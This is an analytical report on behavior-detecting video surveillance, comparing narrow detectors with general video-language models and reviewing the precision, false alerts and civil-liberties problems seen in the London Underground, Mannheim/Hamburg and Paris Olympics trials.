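# Video reasoning models and mass behavioral surveillance

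## Video analytics before and after general video models

Video analytics is software that interprets camera footage. Shops, railways, schools and police forces use it to count people, search recordings and send alerts for a guard or officer to check. Some video analytics, such as face recognition, identifies people. Behavior detection instead flags what people do, such as fighting, falling or leaving a bag behind, and it works just as well on people who haven't been identified.

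For years, nearly all video analytics software consisted of narrow detectors, which recognize a fixed list of objects or events. Companies have since begun connecting cameras to general video models, which researchers call vision-language or video-language models. These models take video, or frames from it, along with a question in ordinary language, and answer in words.

Demand for both earlier video analytics and general video models comes from a shortage of people to watch surveillance footage. In *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance*, a report for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Jay Stanley (2019) cited a 2014 industry estimate of around 40 million surveillance cameras in the United States, or one for every 8.1 people. No one ever watches most of the footage, because recording has become cheap but paying people to watch is still expensive.

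### How long a person can watch a screen

Security writers often say that people can watch a monitor attentively for only 20 minutes. A 1999 guide to school security from the US Office of Justice Programs says that most people's attention falls "well below acceptable levels" after that time. The guide credits experiments that Sandia National Laboratories ran about 20 years earlier, but it gives no sample size or detection rates, which is weak support for such a widely repeated figure.

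Research on vigilance offers better but messier evidence. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published an article on how people's vigilance breaks down during long periods of watching for brief, occasional signals. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research that followed. Mackworth's subjects missed more signals after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline, while urging them to pay attention had no effect. Psychologists still disagree about the cause. Tired watchers may become worse at telling signals from non-signals, become more reluctant to report signals they are unsure of, or stop looking.

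Results with actual camera footage depend heavily on who is watching. In *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance* (Donald, Donald and Thatcher, 2015), 42 full-time operators and 31 novices watched a 90-minute video and tried to spot four kinds of behavior. They caught half of the target behaviors and raised many false alarms. Novices and generalist operators got worse with time. Specialists held steady for an hour and then improved, contrary to any rule that vigilance declines after 20 minutes.

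People watching surveillance video also miss things for reasons other than fatigue. In *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer (2014) had 171 people monitor a staged scene of a scuffle, a drug deal and a bicycle theft. During the scene, a woman walked into the background and either put down a suspicious parcel or stood there dressed as a pirate. Afterwards, 66% of viewers could not correctly report her. The parcel was missed by 55%, although guards are supposed to notice such objects. Watching for 43 minutes instead of two made no significant difference. Experience made no significant difference either, as the 84 infantry personnel who monitored cameras as part of their duties did about as well as the civilians.

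Those viewers had one clear picture to watch, whereas a control room operator has to cover at least 27 scenes, according to *Searching in CCTV*. *Looking for trouble* (Stainer, Scott-Brown and Tatler, 2013) followed two trained operators through their shifts. Both spent most of their searching time on a single selected feed, which they chose by where they expected trouble. Two operators are a tiny sample, but anyone who concentrates on one feed will miss most of what happens on the others.

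### How a narrow detector works

Developers build a narrow detector by collecting images or clips, having people label what each one shows, and training a neural network until its outputs match the labels. For most of the 2010s this was usually a convolutional neural network, which detects edges and textures and combines them into whole shapes. Once installed, the network processes incoming frames and returns a location in the picture and a confidence score for each class it was trained to detect, with no output for anything else.

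Ordinary rules then turn these detections into alerts. The operator draws a zone or a line over the camera's picture and sets thresholds. In a loitering detector, for example, tracking software links the "person" detections from frame to frame, a timer starts when the person enters the zone, and the system sends an alert when the timer passes, say, two minutes. Stanley lists products of this type on sale in 2019: virtual tripwires, wrong-direction alarms, left-luggage detectors, and alarms for a second person slipping through a secure door behind the first. Lowering the confidence threshold lets the software catch more real events, but it also causes more false alerts from things like shadows and shopping trolleys.

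Developers can build a loitering detector without footage of loiterers, because loitering is defined by position and time. But a punch differs from a pat on the back in the movement itself, so to detect punches or faints, a developer needs many labelled clips of each, filmed from enough angles and in enough kinds of light. Labelling is slow and expensive, and video datasets lagged behind image datasets. In 2016 Google released a set of about six million YouTube videos sorted into 4,800 categories. If a customer wants a category that even a set this large lacks, someone has to gather and label new examples and train the network again.

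One older technique uses no labels. Developers train the software on long stretches of normal footage from a single place, and it flags whatever departs from the pattern. But unusual behavior isn't necessarily dangerous. Stanley gives the example of a Black man walking into a very white suburb, who could set off such a system even though nobody programmed it to react to race.

### How a general video model handles a clip

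Suppose a shop sends a ten-second clip of its doorway to a general video model with the question "Did anyone leave a bag behind?" Designs differ in detail, but the usual sequence runs like this:

1. Software samples frames. The camera may record 25 or 30 a second; a common choice is to keep one a second, which leaves ten still pictures.
2. A vision encoder, itself a neural network, turns the pictures into tokens, the units that a language model processes. If the software shrinks each frame to 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into squares of 14 by 14, it gets 16 rows of 16 squares. That makes 256 tokens per frame and 2,560 for the clip, each one a long list of numbers. Many systems merge neighbouring squares to save computing.
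3. The question becomes tokens too, and joins the picture tokens in one sequence. The model then computes how the tokens bear on one another, so that the word "bag" can draw on the squares where something bag-shaped appears, and on the later frames where its owner has gone.
4. The model produces its answer one token at a time: "Yes. A man in a grey coat puts down a backpack near the door and walks out without it."

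To get alerts from a general video model, an operator sets a yes-or-no question in advance and has ordinary software forward every "yes" answer.

None of these steps uses a list of classes. To search for something new, a user changes the question instead of building a new training set, which is possible because the model has already learned from an enormous stock of pictures and text. Stanley (2025), in *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models*, gives the example of a zebra. A narrow detector must be trained on photographs of zebras, whereas a general model might find a zebra without having been trained on any pictures of one, because it has learned that a zebra resembles a horse with stripes.

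The same steps explain some characteristic failures. At one frame a second, a shove that lasts half a second can fall between two samples. A person at the far end of a car park may occupy a single square. More frames and smaller squares help, but they require more tokens, which the customer pays for. A model can also produce a fluent answer when the frames hold too little evidence to support one. Researchers whom Stanley quotes said that most models struggled to count and to judge spatial relationships, and sometimes described things that were not there. Their remarks concern models from early 2025 or before.

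### Live monitoring and retrospective search

Both kinds of software can monitor live video or search stored footage. Live monitoring analyzes footage as the camera films it and sends alerts, so somebody must decide beforehand what should trigger one. With retrospective search, users can decide what to look for after the footage is recorded, once they have a reason to search it.

Software could search video before general video models existed. New York's police had a system built with Microsoft that could reportedly search recordings for a red baseball cap or blue pants. The product BriefCam compressed hours of footage into minutes by showing everyone who had passed a spot at the same time, with filters for attributes such as women or cyclists. Users of these tools chose from a menu of attributes, whereas a general model can take a sentence as the query, or write descriptions of every clip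 for a later text search.

As Stanley pointed out in 2019, video search also works on footage from cameras that have no analytics of their own. Footage from an old, simple camera becomes searchable once someone runs the software on it, and a person who walked past that camera last month could not have known what people would later search the footage for.

### What changed between 2019 and 2025

Stanley's 2025 article describes three effects of general models. They recognize far more, including context and whole scenes, without special training for each thing. They are cheap enough for small security firms to build on, at roughly ten cents per hour of video by Stanley's estimate. People can also control them in everyday language, and Stanley's sample commands range from "text me if the dog jumps on the couch" to "alert me if a Black man enters the neighborhood".

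Stanley predicted the second effect in the 2019 report, writing that analyzing video would become as cheap as collecting it and that cloud services would put analytics within reach of a corner store. He included plain-language control only in an imagined scene, where an official asks for everybody a suspect has appeared with in public over 18 months.

The report did not predict where the wider capability would come from. It described labelled datasets as the currency of the field, predicted that self-driving cars would advance the research, and acknowledged that progress might stall. The jump in capability came instead from language models, whose developers were mostly not thinking about cameras.

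The 2025 article gives decent evidence that operators could ask new kinds of question but much weaker evidence of how often the answers were right, so the size of the improvement is harder to judge. Its most enthusiastic source is the chief executive of Ambient.ai, which sells security analytics. The only independent test it mentions, by the trade analysts IPVM, covered a single product and found its results partly "incredibly impressive" and partly "incredibly bad".

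### Why rare events produce false alerts

"How often it is right" can mean several things, and vendors tend to quote the flattering one. Four quantities keep them apart:

- The detection rate, *d*, is the share of real target events that the software flags.
- The false alarm rate, *f*, is the share of harmless moments that it flags.
- The base rate, *b*, is the share of all the footage that contains the target event.
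- Precision is the share of alerts that are correct.

Precision follows from the other three:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{d \times b}{d \times b + f \times (1 - b)}$$

The numerator is the share of all footage that produces a correct alert, and the denominator is that share plus the share that produces a false alert.

In a hypothetical town, 70 cameras produce about 100,000 one-minute clips a day. Ten of those clips show a fight, so *b* is 0.0001. The detector correctly classifies 99% of fight clips and 99% of harmless clips, so *d* is 0.99 and *f* is 0.01. It will flag about 9.9 of the ten fight clips and 1% of the 99,990 harmless ones, or roughly 1,000. Precision is 9.9 divided by 1,009.8, or just under 1%, so staff get about a hundred false alerts for every real one.

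Improving the detection rate barely helps here. A detector that caught all ten fights would still have a precision of about 1%. For even half the alerts to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about one in 10,000 harmless clips. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because software that never flagged anything would classify about 99.99% of these clips correctly. Stanley wrote in 2019 that vendors and academics often claimed success rates above 90%, but that an error rate of one or two percent can make a system useless when thousands of people pass a camera.

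The usual remedy is human review, in which a person checks each alert before anyone acts. But in the invented town only one alert in a hundred is real, and people are bad at spotting such rare targets. Näsholm and colleagues cite a simulated luggage-screening experiment in which viewers missed 7% of targets when half the bags contained one, and 30% when one bag in a hundred did. These numbers may not apply to checking alerts, which is a different task. Still, low precision seems likely to leave the reviewer with some of the boredom that the software was meant to relieve.

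This problem is usually much less severe in retrospective search. A detective who knows that a fight broke out near the station between nine and ten can limit the search to the cameras there and that hour. The base rate of fights is far higher in that footage, so a much smaller share of the model's matches are false, even with the same error rates.

### Harm from errors and harm from accuracy

Stanley wrote of video analytics in 2019 that people should be both "scared that it won't work" and "scared that it will". The two fears require different evidence. When the software is wrong, it harms the people it wrongly flags, as when a guard confronts a shopper or police arrive expecting a weapon. In a 2025 article, Stanley located the danger in software just reliable enough that its users stop double-checking. Assessing the fear that the software won't work requires evidence about error rates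 and whose behavior it misreads.

Accurate software can also cause harm. It can record who met whom and log every minor violation, such as a dropped receipt or a car left 30 seconds past the meter, that towns have tolerated because enforcement took too many officers. People who know that software is analyzing their movements may also behave more cautiously, even if no human ever looks. Better models reduce false accusations but make this kind of monitoring easier. If a homeowner asks for an alert whenever a Black man enters the neighborhood, a model with 100% precision does more harm than one that is often wrong.

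## Early trials of behavior detection in London and Mannheim

Public authorities in Britain and Germany tested detectors built for specific tasks on passengers and passers-by before general video models became a practical alternative. Transport for London (TfL), which runs the London Underground, tried them at one station for a year. Police in Mannheim, Germany, began a trial in 2018, and Hamburg's police started testing the same software in 2023.

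### Willesden Green station

TfL chose Willesden Green, on the Jubilee line, because many passengers use it and few staff work there. The trial ran from October 2022 to the end of September 2023 and used the station's existing analogue cameras, which were about 20 years old. Most of what is known about the trial comes from TfL's *Smart Stations*, a redacted end-of-trial report released with slides and a data protection assessment.

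TfL and the station's staff began with 77 possible uses and settled on 11, most of them about safety rather than crime. Staff would get an alert if someone fell, went onto the track, left a bag behind, carried a weapon, sat on a bench for more than ten minutes or stood over the yellow line for more than 30 seconds. TfL based some of its time limits on how people had behaved before suicide attempts. Wheelchairs also triggered alerts because the station has no lift.

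A processor at the station analyzed the pictures ten times a second. When it detected one of the triggers, a notification appeared on an iPad beside the supervisor's computer, with still images in which the software had blurred all faces. The supervisor could mark the alert as valid and needing action, valid but needing none, or invalid. TfL had agreed with the trade unions that using the system would be voluntary. 25 supervisors and managers used it, though they acknowledged fewer alerts in the later months.

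TfL counted over 44,000 alerts, of which over 19,000, or about 55 a day, went to supervisors in real time. It says the other 25,000 were nearly all about fare evasion, which doesn't quite match its separate count of over 26,000 fare evasion alerts. The counts include alerts from staged tests.

| Trigger | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Fare evasion (not sent to station staff) | over 26,000 |
| Entering a closed platform or passing the gate at a platform's end | just over 7,000 |
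| Standing over the yellow line | 2,194 |
| Sitting on a bench for over ten minutes | 1,953 |
| Unfolded bikes and e-scooters | 644 |
| Passengers stuck at the gates or stairs | 127 |
| Unattended items | 76 |
| Raised arms | 66 |
| Wheelchairs | 59 |
| Weapons | 6 |

Some alerts were useful. The software detected several passengers who had fallen and needed help, and more than 300 alerts led a supervisor to announce that people should stand behind the yellow line. The six weapon alerts probably came from rehearsals, in which a police firearms officer carried a machete and a handgun around the closed station. TfL had no reports of real weapons during the trial.

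### Wrong alerts and useless alerts

According to TfL's slides, staff marked only 1% of alerts as invalid, which would mean a precision of about 99%. That figure is hard to believe because supervisors left more than a third of the alerts unacknowledged and answered some of the others hours or days late. TfL also says the software produced "high numbers of false alerts" for bikes and scooters because it couldn't tell an e-scooter from a child's scooter. If even a third of the 644 bike and scooter alerts were wrong, those errors alone would exceed 1% of the 19,000 alerts that supervisors received.

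Children caused a different kind of error. The software flagged "tailgating", when two people pass through a ticket gate together. At the start and end of the school day, it flagged large numbers of parents walking through with a child. It had recognized the movement correctly, but the parents weren't evading fares. TfL fixed this by having the software ignore tailgating by anyone shorter than the gate.

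Other alerts were accurate but useless. The litter detector picked up newspapers and paper cups so well that staff got annoyed and had it switched off. At one platform gate, the software correctly detected the driver in a forbidden area every time a train terminated. A supervisor could mark such an alert "valid", so TfL couldn't use even a reliable precision figure to work out how many alerts were worth sending.

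TfL had also hoped to detect aggression, but it lacked the training examples. It used raised arms as a substitute because aggressive people often raise their arms. However, people also raise their arms to wave or stretch, and someone can shout threats without raising theirs. TfL suggested that a frightened employee who couldn't reach a radio could raise both arms to call for help. That is a sensible use, but it relies on a deliberate signal rather than detecting aggression. Staff reported no workplace violence during the trial, so nobody learned whether the system would have detected any.

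The detector for people on the floor also flagged rough sleepers and beggars at both entrances. TfL says that this let staff watch them remotely and offer care. But the same alerts could just as easily help staff move them on, and the report doesn't record what happened to any of them.

### How TfL came to unblur faces

Under TfL's original design principles, the software would blur every face and TfL would keep images for only 14 days. TfL planned to use fare evasion data for statistics. It ruled out live alerts because it and the unions feared that staff who confronted evaders might be attacked.

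After six months, TfL extended the trial and changed its main purpose to catching repeat fare evaders. It updated its data protection assessment so that the software would no longer blur images of suspected fare evaders, and staff could use the images to identify and prosecute people. It also asked for a way to link incidents involving the same person and to keep images of repeat offenders for longer than 14 days.

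The new process relied on staff, not face recognition, to identify repeat evaders. A member of staff who saw one would file a report. An inspector would then look for a matching alert and ask that staff member to confirm that the pictures showed the same person. If the linked alerts revealed a pattern, such as a trip at seven every weekday morning, inspectors could wait at the station. TfL also discussed giving images to the British Transport Police to find out where frequent evaders lived. Staff filed only a handful of reports, and TfL ran out of time before it could build any cases.

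Privacy specialists call this kind of widening "function creep", a term listed in the glossary of TfL's own assessment form. TfL followed its procedure. Its privacy team approved the change, and any prosecution would have had to rest on a witness statement from staff rather than on an alert. But TfL answered "None" to the form's question about how much control people would have over the use of their data. The change also made errors more serious. While faces were blurred, wrongly flagging a passenger only distorted a statistic, but afterwards it left TfL with a recognizable picture of that person as a suspected offender.

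Campaigners objected to the trial as a whole. In Big Brother Watch's *London Underground uses AI to monitor commuters’ behaviour in a new trail* (2024), the privacy group's Madeleine Stone called such monitoring "a slippery slope towards a surveillance state". ActonW3's *TfL Plans Use of AI to Identify Risks on Platforms* describes TfL's next, narrower trial, at Custom House station, in which software looks for people and objects on the tracks. Similar trials are planned elsewhere.

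### Stick figures in Mannheim

German police need specific legal permission to analyze public camera footage automatically. The state of Baden-Württemberg, where Mannheim lies, changed its police law in November 2017 to allow software that looks for patterns of behavior suggesting a crime. According to Fraunhofer IOSB, the research institute that developed the software, the law permits this at crime hotspots, at endangered sites and at public events under threat of terrorism. Mannheim's trial began on December 3, 2018, under the hotspot rule, which covers places where crime is clearly higher than in the rest of the municipality and likely to continue. Rheinneckarblog reported that the state contributed about 700,000 euros and the city 900,000.

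In *Human Activity Recognition*, the media scholars Schabacher and Spallinger (2025) describe how the software works. It first finds each person in the picture and draws a box around them. Inside the box it locates points such as the head and elbows, and joins them into a stick figure. It then looks for unusual movements and classifies them as, for example, a punch or a kick. If enough suspicious movements build up within a set period, it alerts an officer. Otherwise it deletes the data after a short time, such as a minute. Using more points per body makes the figure more accurate but slows the analysis, which matters if officers are supposed to arrive during a fight.

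Like TfL, the developers couldn't find enough footage of real violence. Action films didn't help, because they show fights up close, well lit and centered in the frame. So police trainers staged attacks in Mannheim's squares in 2018, 2020 and 2022, following a script that police and researchers had written together. They threw punches, kicked from various angles and attacked with knives, while colleagues kept the public away. The 2020 sessions produced 136 video sequences, 120 of them fights.

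When the Mannheim project launched, the detectives' union BDK listed falls among the movements that the software would detect (*Intelligente Videoüberwachung an Kriminalitätsbrennpunkten in Mannheim gestartet*, 2018). The trainers had staged falls too. But the project's leader later told Schabacher and Spallinger that the police had no legal basis for detecting falls automatically, although the software could have done it. The law was written to limit surveillance to signs of crime, and it also ruled out one of the most clearly helpful uses of surveillance. In London, a passenger who collapsed would trigger an alert.

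The Mannheim trial grew slowly, and by 2024 behavior detection ran on 16 of the 68 cameras in the city center. In December 2023, the state's interior ministry told state legislators that the system's results were "very reliable and robust" (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, *Projekt „Intelligente Videoüberwachung“ in Mannheim kurz vor dem Abschluss*, 2023). The ministry also wrote that the software wasn't ready for the market, that the police used its alerts only to develop it further, and that nobody logged those alerts in a standard way. It therefore couldn't say how many real incidents the software had found, and it had little basis for calling the results reliable.

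In AlgorithmWatch's *In Mannheim, an automated system reports hugs to the police*, Markus Müller of Fraunhofer, who was involved in the trial, says officers at first switched behavior detection off because it flagged so many movements. Later it mistook hugs for strangling. Müller said this isn't necessarily a problem, because a stranger might hug someone against their will, and an officer should take a look. That is a fair argument for human review, but it would justify an alert for almost any physical contact.

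### Hamburg's 1,140 alerts

Figures are available for a trial in Hamburg, unlike the one in Mannheim. From July to September 2023, Hamburg police ran the software on four of the 22 cameras at Hansaplatz, a square where many homeless people spend time. They wanted to see whether software trained in Mannheim would work elsewhere without further training. According to Euro Security, the software looked for hitting, kicking, pushing and groups of onlookers, and sent alerts to the local police station.

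Schabacher and Spallinger report that the software sent about 1,140 alerts. Eleven were relevant to the police, and only one of those involved a crime. The software missed one other relevant incident, so it detected eleven of twelve, which officials reported as a hit rate of 92%.

The 92% detection rate does not reflect the more than 1,100 false alerts. Only 11 of the 1,140 alerts were correct, a precision of just under 1%. The detection rate is also uncertain because it is based on only twelve incidents. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to nearly 100%, and that range assumes the police knew about every incident the software missed.

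The low precision was still manageable in this trial, because 1,140 alerts over three months come to about a dozen a day, which a police station can check. At the same rate per camera, all 22 cameras on the square would produce nearly 70 a day, and a citywide system far more.

Aussiedlerbote's *Police want to expand intelligent video surveillance* describes police plans for a two-year follow-up project and possibly more cameras, despite several protests. The OECD's *AI Surveillance Cameras Detect Violent Incidents in Hamburg* (2025) reports that by November 2025 the software was running at Hansaplatz and at Hachmannplatz, beside the main station. The entry also reports that the software detected a dangerous assault, the kind of case it was built for, in time for police to step in, but it doesn't give the number of false alerts.

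### Do stick figures protect privacy and prevent bias?

Officials present the stick figure as a safeguard. Euro Security reported at the Hamburg launch that the software records no biometric data and doesn't determine anyone's age, gender or ethnicity. Mannheim's city government argues in its statement to the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg that officers, who now watch the cameras continuously, would see much less of what ordinary people do if they looked only when the software sent an alert.

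Hamburg's numbers support that argument, since a dozen short checks a day reveal far less than constant viewing. But police observers in Mannheim still continuously watch ordinary video from all 68 cameras, and the stick figures exist only inside the software. The police also store the footage for 72 hours. To stop watching continuously, they would have to trust the software to miss very little, and they have published no evidence that it misses so little.

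Stick figures aren't fully anonymous either. Schabacher and Spallinger point to research on recognizing people by the way they walk, which suggests that body movements alone can identify someone. Developing the software also requires real footage. The police save the scenes that trigger alerts for further training. After a data protection review, they also give Fraunhofer footage from criminal cases on external drives.

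A member of Digitalcourage, a German digital rights group, also objected in an interview with Schabacher and Spallinger that once the cameras and computers are in place, the police could switch from stick figures to face recognition with a software update. In Mannheim they would first need a change in the law, but the state of Hesse has already begun to change its own. In December 2024 it added movement recognition to its police law as a first stage, which can be followed by automatic tracking and biometric identification of people.

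The claim about bias is partly right. Software that receives only the positions of joints can't react to skin color directly. But the system first has to find people in the ordinary picture, and if it finds some people less reliably, their stick figures will be less accurate. The examples of violence it learned from also come largely from police trainers following a script. That may make it worse at interpreting the movements of children, or of adults who move unusually because of a disability, though nobody has published a test of this.

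Bias can also enter before and after the software runs. Officials choose which squares to watch, and officers see a person's skin color as soon as they open an alert. At Alter Messplatz, one of Mannheim's test sites, everyone AlgorithmWatch's reporter asked about the frequent identity checks said police racially profiled the young people there. The reporter's conversations were not a survey, but if these people are right, a mistaken alert about a hug could lead police to check some people and not others.

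### What the trials didn't measure

To find out how many events a detector misses, someone has to watch footage in which it raised no alert. TfL's team watched several hours of recordings for missed fare evasion and used the cases it found to retrain the software. Alerts then rose sharply, which suggests that the software had been missing many cases, but TfL never published the number. Police in Mannheim were better placed to measure misses, because officers watching the ordinary video spotted 552 incidents in the first ten months of 2023. The police could have checked how many of those the software had flagged on the cameras where it ran, but they published no such comparison.

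Neither TfL nor the German police reported error rates by age, sex, ethnicity or disability. Stick figures make such a test harder because they leave out most of the information needed to sort people into groups. A tester would need the original video, which the police delete quickly for good privacy reasons.

The effect on crime is also unknown. Fare evasion counts rose partly because TfL had improved the detector, so they can't show whether more or fewer people were dodging fares. Crime in Mannheim's hotspots had already fallen between 2015 and 2017, before the trial began, so any later drop is hard to attribute to the software. Officials often cite surveys instead. In the latest one, from 2022 and 2023, 58% of respondents said video surveillance made them feel safer. But only about a fifth of the people invited took part, and their sense of safety doesn't show whether the software prevented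 any violence.

The interior ministry extended the Mannheim trial to November 2026 and promised the Baden-Württemberg state parliament a scientific evaluation in early 2027, more than eight years after the launch. Because the police kept no standard log of alerts in the first five years, the evaluators will have to rely mainly on whatever records the police kept after that.

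## The French Olympic experiment and the laws that followed

Article 10 of France's law on the Paris Olympics, dated May 19, 2023, let police and transport operators run a trial of live video analytics until March 31, 2025. It made the trial conditional on an independent evaluation, which the government had to send to Parliament three months before that date. Parliament has since extended the trial, first to 2027 and then to 2030.

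Towns such as Nice and Marseille had bought video analytics before any law covered it. When campaigners sued, the courts mostly rejected their cases without deciding whether the software was legal. In 2022 the data protection authority, the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), argued that software for detecting suspicious behavior changed street surveillance in degree and nature, so Parliament had to decide whether to allow it. The 2023 law allowed police to use video analytics for live monitoring only within the experiment.

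### What the 2023 law allowed

Police and fire services could use the software, as could the security staff of SNCF, the national railway, and RATP, which runs the Paris metro. They could use it only to protect sporting, recreational or cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. It could cover the venue, its surroundings and the public transport serving it. A prefect, the state's local representative, had to approve each use, for no more than a month at a time.

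A government decree listed the eight things the software could detect: abandoned objects, weapons, people or vehicles going the wrong way, people or vehicles in a forbidden or sensitive area, someone on the ground after a fall, crowd movements, excessive crowd density, and fires.

The law banned face recognition, any other use of biometric data, and links to other databases. The software could analyze only live video, so police couldn't use it to search recordings for an offender. An alert could not by itself justify a prosecution or any other decision about a person. The Constitutional Council, which reviews laws before they take effect, approved these rules in May 2023. It added that a prefect must withdraw permission to use the software as soon as the reasons for granting it no longer apply.

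Different rules cover retrospective search. Police investigating a crime may run analysis software on recordings under a judge's authority. In December 2024 the CNIL gave formal notice to the interior ministry and six towns over their use of BriefCam, the video search product. The CNIL had learned of one investigation in which police used the product's face recognition.

Most of what is known about the Olympic experiment comes from *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the report of the evaluation committee that the law created. The independent half of the committee included members of Parliament, academics, a judge and a lawyer. The other half represented the technology's users, including the Paris police, SNCF and RATP. Committee members visited control rooms, but the operators supplied the alert counts, and each chose its own indicators.

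The interior ministry bought the software centrally and narrowed the experiment further by excluding drones and software that keeps learning from the footage it analyzes. The Paris police, SNCF and RATP all used a product from the French company Wintics, while the town of Cannes used one from Videtics, a competitor. Together they ran the software on about 800 cameras in about 70 places, at some 30 events, at a cost of roughly 900,000 euros.

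Alerts to staff identified the camera, the time and the type of event, but did not mark anything on the picture. RATP would have liked a marker, while SNCF preferred its staff to examine the picture without being steered by the software.

### How often the alerts were right

The Comité d'évaluation judged the software broadly satisfactory at detecting intrusion, wrong-way movement and crowd density. It found the results uncertain for crowd movements, uneven for abandoned objects and firearms, and very poor for fires and fallen people. These are the main counts from the three large operators:

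| Event | Operator and period | Alerts | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | RATP, Olympics | 1,546 | 1,222 | 79% |
| Intrusion | SNCF, six events | 893 | 660 | 74% |
| Wrong-way movement | Paris police, Paralympics | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| Crowd density | RATP, Olympics | 346 | 305 | 88% |
| Crowd density | Paris police, Paralympics | 401 | 359 | 90% |
| Crowd movement | Paris police, Paralympics | 2 | 2 | too few to say |
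| Abandoned objects | RATP, Olympics | 193 | 42 | 22% |
| Abandoned objects | SNCF, six events | 629 | 206 | 33% |
| Fire | Paris police, Paralympics | 7 | 4 | too few to say |

The police kept no statistics during the Olympics, saying that officers weren't yet used to the software. Their Paralympic figures leave out intrusions, although police were using the software to detect intrusions at the rowing venue in Vaires-sur-Marne.

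SNCF also reported that more than 80% of its 989 alerts during the Olympics were correct, which doesn't fit its other figures. Of those alerts, 270 were for abandoned objects, and 168 of these were false. SNCF counted only 660 correct intrusion alerts across all six events. Even if all 660 had come during the Olympics, at most about 78% of the 989 alerts could have been correct.

The results in Cannes were far worse at first. During the film festival in May 2024, 17 cameras produced 37,194 alerts in 13 days, or about two a minute, day and night, for a single police officer on each shift. Officers processed 25,639 of them, and none required anyone to go and look. The town later chose cameras mounted lower and raised the alert thresholds, and officers found the system much more manageable. At the Nice-Cannes marathon, though, the wrong-way detector had its directions reversed, and the supplier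 fixed it only after the race.

Operators could make precision look better by setting thresholds high. Some asked for a density alert only when more than ten people stood together at over five per square meter. RATP set the speed threshold for crowd-movement alerts so high that it received none during the Olympics, though it had received one earlier, at a Taylor Swift concert. Such settings could also have caused the software to miss a dangerous crowd.

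Nobody knows how many events the software missed. The committee repeatedly asked operators to check samples of footage for missed events, but only some did, and only occasionally. SNCF compared its incident reports with the alerts and found no missed event on the cameras and dates concerned. The police ran no such checks until the committee visited Vaires-sur-Marne, where the software had flagged two police patrols in a closed area. At the committee's request, officers confirmed that no other patrol had gone there that day. The committee had also wanted staff to stage intrusions and leave bags unattended, which would have been a simple way to measure the detection rate.

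### Why intrusion is easier than an abandoned bag

Loitering, intrusion, wrong-way movement and crowd density can be defined by where people are and which way they move, so the software doesn't have to work out what anyone is doing or why.

Drawing the zone is difficult because the camera flattens a three-dimensional scene. Someone standing safely on a platform can appear to have their head and chest over the track. At first, SNCF's software flagged passengers getting on and off trains. At Vaires-sur-Marne, wind-blown branches, animals and insects set off intrusion alerts.

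A bag is abandoned only if its owner has left, so the software has to work out who owns it. It often failed when the owner was sitting down, stood partly behind the luggage or wore clothes the color of the floor. It also missed abandoned bags when a stranger stood beside them. This mistake was hard to avoid because the law barred the software from identifying people, so it couldn't tell the stranger from the owner. The committee asked whether a future law should let software match people by features such as the color of their clothes. This would help the software detect abandoned bags, but it would also help operators follow individuals.

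The software also has to distinguish abandoned objects from things that belong in a station. Of SNCF's 168 false alerts for abandoned objects during the Olympics, 94 were for station furniture and 35 for things like puddles and reflections. More seriously, the software sometimes mistook people, particularly homeless people, for objects when they were sitting or standing still. A guard responding to such an alert expects a suspicious package and finds someone who has only stayed in one place.

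The software detected fires and falls by their appearance, and many harmless things look similar. The fire detectors reacted to headlights, flashing emergency lights, illuminated signs, and fountains at sunrise. In Cannes, the fall detector identified the pavement as a person. The Paris police stopped trying to detect falls during the setup phase because the software could not distinguish people from objects of about the same size. Even software that recognized people perfectly would have had to distinguish someone who had collapsed from someone who had chosen to lie down.

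Only Cannes tested weapon detection, because Wintics considered its own technology too weak. At the festival, the software flagged outstretched arms and people scratching their noses, but missed some of the guns that police officers wore close to their bodies. By the Christmas market, it could detect soldiers' rifles but also flagged toy pistols. Only one weapon alert sent officers to the scene, and it was triggered by a blunt sword that someone had won at a fairground stall.

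### What staff did with correct alerts

Some alerts were correct but useless, as with the litter detector in London. Of its 270 Olympic alerts for abandoned objects, SNCF judged 102 technically correct, but 81 of those were for cleaning equipment. It considered only the other 21 relevant, about 8% of the total.

RATP's figures show an even larger gap. Its Olympic intrusion, density and abandoned-object detectors sent 2,085 alerts, of which 1,569 (75%) were correct. Staff passed 14 of the 2,085 alerts (0.7%) on to the security control post as operationally relevant, close to the share that police in Hamburg found relevant. A politician could truthfully cite either the 75% or the 0.7% to describe how well the software worked.

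Few alerts led anyone to act on the ground. The Comité d'évaluation counted one police intervention that would not have happened without the software, and seven by SNCF, mostly for people in forbidden areas. RATP's control post looked into 62 cases and sent staff to a few of them. The Games were a poor test of the software, because police, soldiers and volunteers were already standing in most of the places that the cameras covered. At Roland-Garros and other well-guarded venues, they could learn little from an alert.

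The software was most useful where few people were watching but someone could still get there quickly. At Vaires-sur-Marne it covered a large uninhabited area across the river from the competition, with bicycle patrols nearby and drones to check alerts. SNCF kept it switched off in stations where no one could respond in time. One police operator told the committee that the technology was "perhaps the future, not the present".

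### Did the experiment harm civil liberties?

The committee concluded that the experiment, as it stood, did not harm civil liberties in its design or use. It found no operator that had gone beyond the permitted events and places, and some were very cautious. At Versailles, police wanted to know who was damaging fiber-optic cables but doubted that the law let them use the software to find out. People watched the footage instead and found that a stone marten was responsible. The committee did find one procedural failure. The police prefect signed the order for the start of the Olympics on July 25, 2024, but published it five days later, which made it harder for anyone to challenge the surveillance in court.

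The committee interviewed two campaign groups that disagreed with it about biometric data. La Quadrature du Net said that a person's silhouette could count as biometric, and the Ligue des droits de l'Homme said the same of the way someone walks. French and European law define biometric data as physical or behavioral characteristics that allow or confirm someone's unique identification. The committee replied that the software didn't use silhouettes to uniquely identify people. This seems right for a product that outputs only "intrusion, camera 12", but staff who receive the alert can then follow the person from camera to camera by eye, as the committee acknowledged.

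The groups' larger objection was that the Olympics served as a pretext. They expected people to get used to the software, Parliament to make it permanent, and face recognition to follow. The Ligue also feared that staff would obey alerts instead of looking for danger themselves, and that authorities would replace people on the ground with cameras. The committee examined whether operators had followed the rules and treated future uses as a political choice outside its remit, so it largely did not address what legalizing the software would lead to.

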